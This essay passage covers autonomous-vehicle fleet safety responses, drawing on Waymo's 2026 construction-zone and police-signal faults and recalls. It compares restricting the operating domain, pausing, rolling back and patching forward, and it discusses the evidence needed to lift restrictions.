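Waymo lifted its freeway limits too early. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures, according to its filing with NHTSA. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day until it could find and address the root causes.

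According to the filing, the cars in the May events may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better information about planned closures could help prevent events like those in Phoenix, but a car that swerves into a closed lane to avoid something else needs a different fix. The June software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also enabled more help from remote staff. The first cars got the new software 28 days after the May restriction.

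The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing three cars that entered an active construction zone near Burlingame and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November the company filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless cars. The Straits Times confirms the filing and reports that the remedy was still in development.

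The incidents may have been a regression, if a later release undid the June remedy. But the remedy might never have covered closures of this kind, and the cars may also have met more closures because Waymo had expanded its service area in August. The eleven incidents happened over 40 days. At that rate, there would have been about 27 more between 25 June, when Waymo reopened freeways, and October. None appear in the recall reports, but the reports may cover only the period that Waymo reviewed.

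Waymo's engineers could run the June software on recordings of the October closures. If it stayed out of the closed lanes, a later change probably caused the problem, and a rollback would be worth considering. But returning the whole fleet to the June software would also have removed the later fix for police hand signals.

That fix followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The first cars got new software about four months after the crash, and the last after about six months. Waymo could hardly have avoided such intersections in the meantime, because police start directing traffic wherever a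 crash or a power cut requires it.

### Choosing between the four responses

An operator with a faulty version can restrict the ODD, pause the fleet, roll back, or release a newer version with a fix ("patch forward").

| Response | Best for a fault that | Time to take effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the ODD | Depends on a place, time or kind of weather the operator can identify beforehand | The same day for Waymo's flood limits | Lost trips and routes |
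| Pause the fleet | Could cause serious harm anywhere | Hours, as vehicles reach a safe place to stop | All service stops |
| Roll back | Came with a recent release, while the previous version still fits the robots | Less than a day for Tesla to begin | Recent improvements and fixes |
| Patch forward | Exists in every usable version, or has a cause that engineers understand | About a day for Tesla's 10.3.1, six months for Waymo's police-signal fix | Development and testing time, and possible new regressions |

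The first three limit harm quickly, and a patch removes the fault, so operators usually combine them. Tesla rolled back and then patched, while Waymo restricted its ODD and then patched. The school-bus fault is an exception. Waymo apparently had an earlier version without the fault but sent out a newer one, for reasons it has not made public. By then the earlier version was more than two months old, and returning to it might have brought back faults that Waymo had since fixed.

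The best response also depends on the operator's business. Suppose a robotaxi company and a trucking company both find that their new version brakes late for cyclists crossing a highway. The robotaxi company can stop driving on highways for a few weeks and still serve the city. The same restriction would stop most of the trucking company's business, so it has much more reason to keep a compatible older version ready.

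Restricting the ODD can have drawbacks even for a robotaxi company. Engadget notes that losing California's freeways could change Waymo's routes, ride lengths and prices compared with Uber and Lyft. Trips moved from freeways to city streets also pass more pedestrians and cyclists, so a restriction avoids one risk but increases another. The company also learns less about the fault, though Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, possibly outside California, according to Engadget.

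Pausing a fleet is simple for warehouse arms, which can stop where they are as long as they aren't holding something over a person. Cars that stop in traffic cause new problems, so unless the fault is extremely dangerous, a pause should let them finish their trips or drive to a depot. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. If that is right, a full pause would put some riders in more dangerous cars, since passengers would have to travel some other way. But the figure is the company's own and describes its driving overall, so it doesn't justify keeping the cars on freeways they handle badly.

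Patching a forgotten skill may need little retraining, as it did in the simulated arm tasks. But retraining could damage other skills, so the patch needs the same tests as any other candidate. An operator in a hurry will be tempted to test only the repaired skill. A rollback or restriction reduces the pressure to hurry, because the robots are no longer exposed to the fault while the tests run.

An operator also has to decide how much evidence justifies a restriction. Waymo's committee began its review of the Phoenix events nine days after the first car entered a construction zone, and one day after five more had done so. An advance rule suspending driverless freeway trips after any such entry, until engineers had reviewed it, could have prevented the five. It would also have halted that service for up to nine days over what might have been an isolated mistake. But an operator can lift a restriction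 as quickly as it imposes one, while a rollback might bring back old faults, so a restriction can be justified by less evidence than a rollback.

Lifting a restriction needs strong evidence, and Waymo's cars re-entered closed lanes after both its April measures and its June remedy. Suppose cars wrongly entered one closure in 500 before a fix. If the fix did nothing, they would still have a 5% chance of passing 1,500 closures in a row without an error, so even that record would be only fairly good evidence of an improvement. Fifty test cars with safety drivers, each passing two closures a night, would need 15 nights to reach 1,500. The closures also have to be varied, because cars that respect closed ramps may still drive between cones to avoid a hazard. For the DMV to reopen California's freeways to its cars, Waymo also has to show that they can detect and respond to a range of road situations,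 including construction zones and emergency vehicles.

After rolling back a retrained fleet, operators also need to deal with the withdrawn version's recordings, which remain in the archive. Recordings in which cyclists got out of the way of a late-braking truck could teach the next version to brake late too. Operators can prevent this by labelling each recording with the version that was driving, keeping the withdrawn version's driving out of the examples that later versions learn to imitate, and adding its failures to the regression suite.
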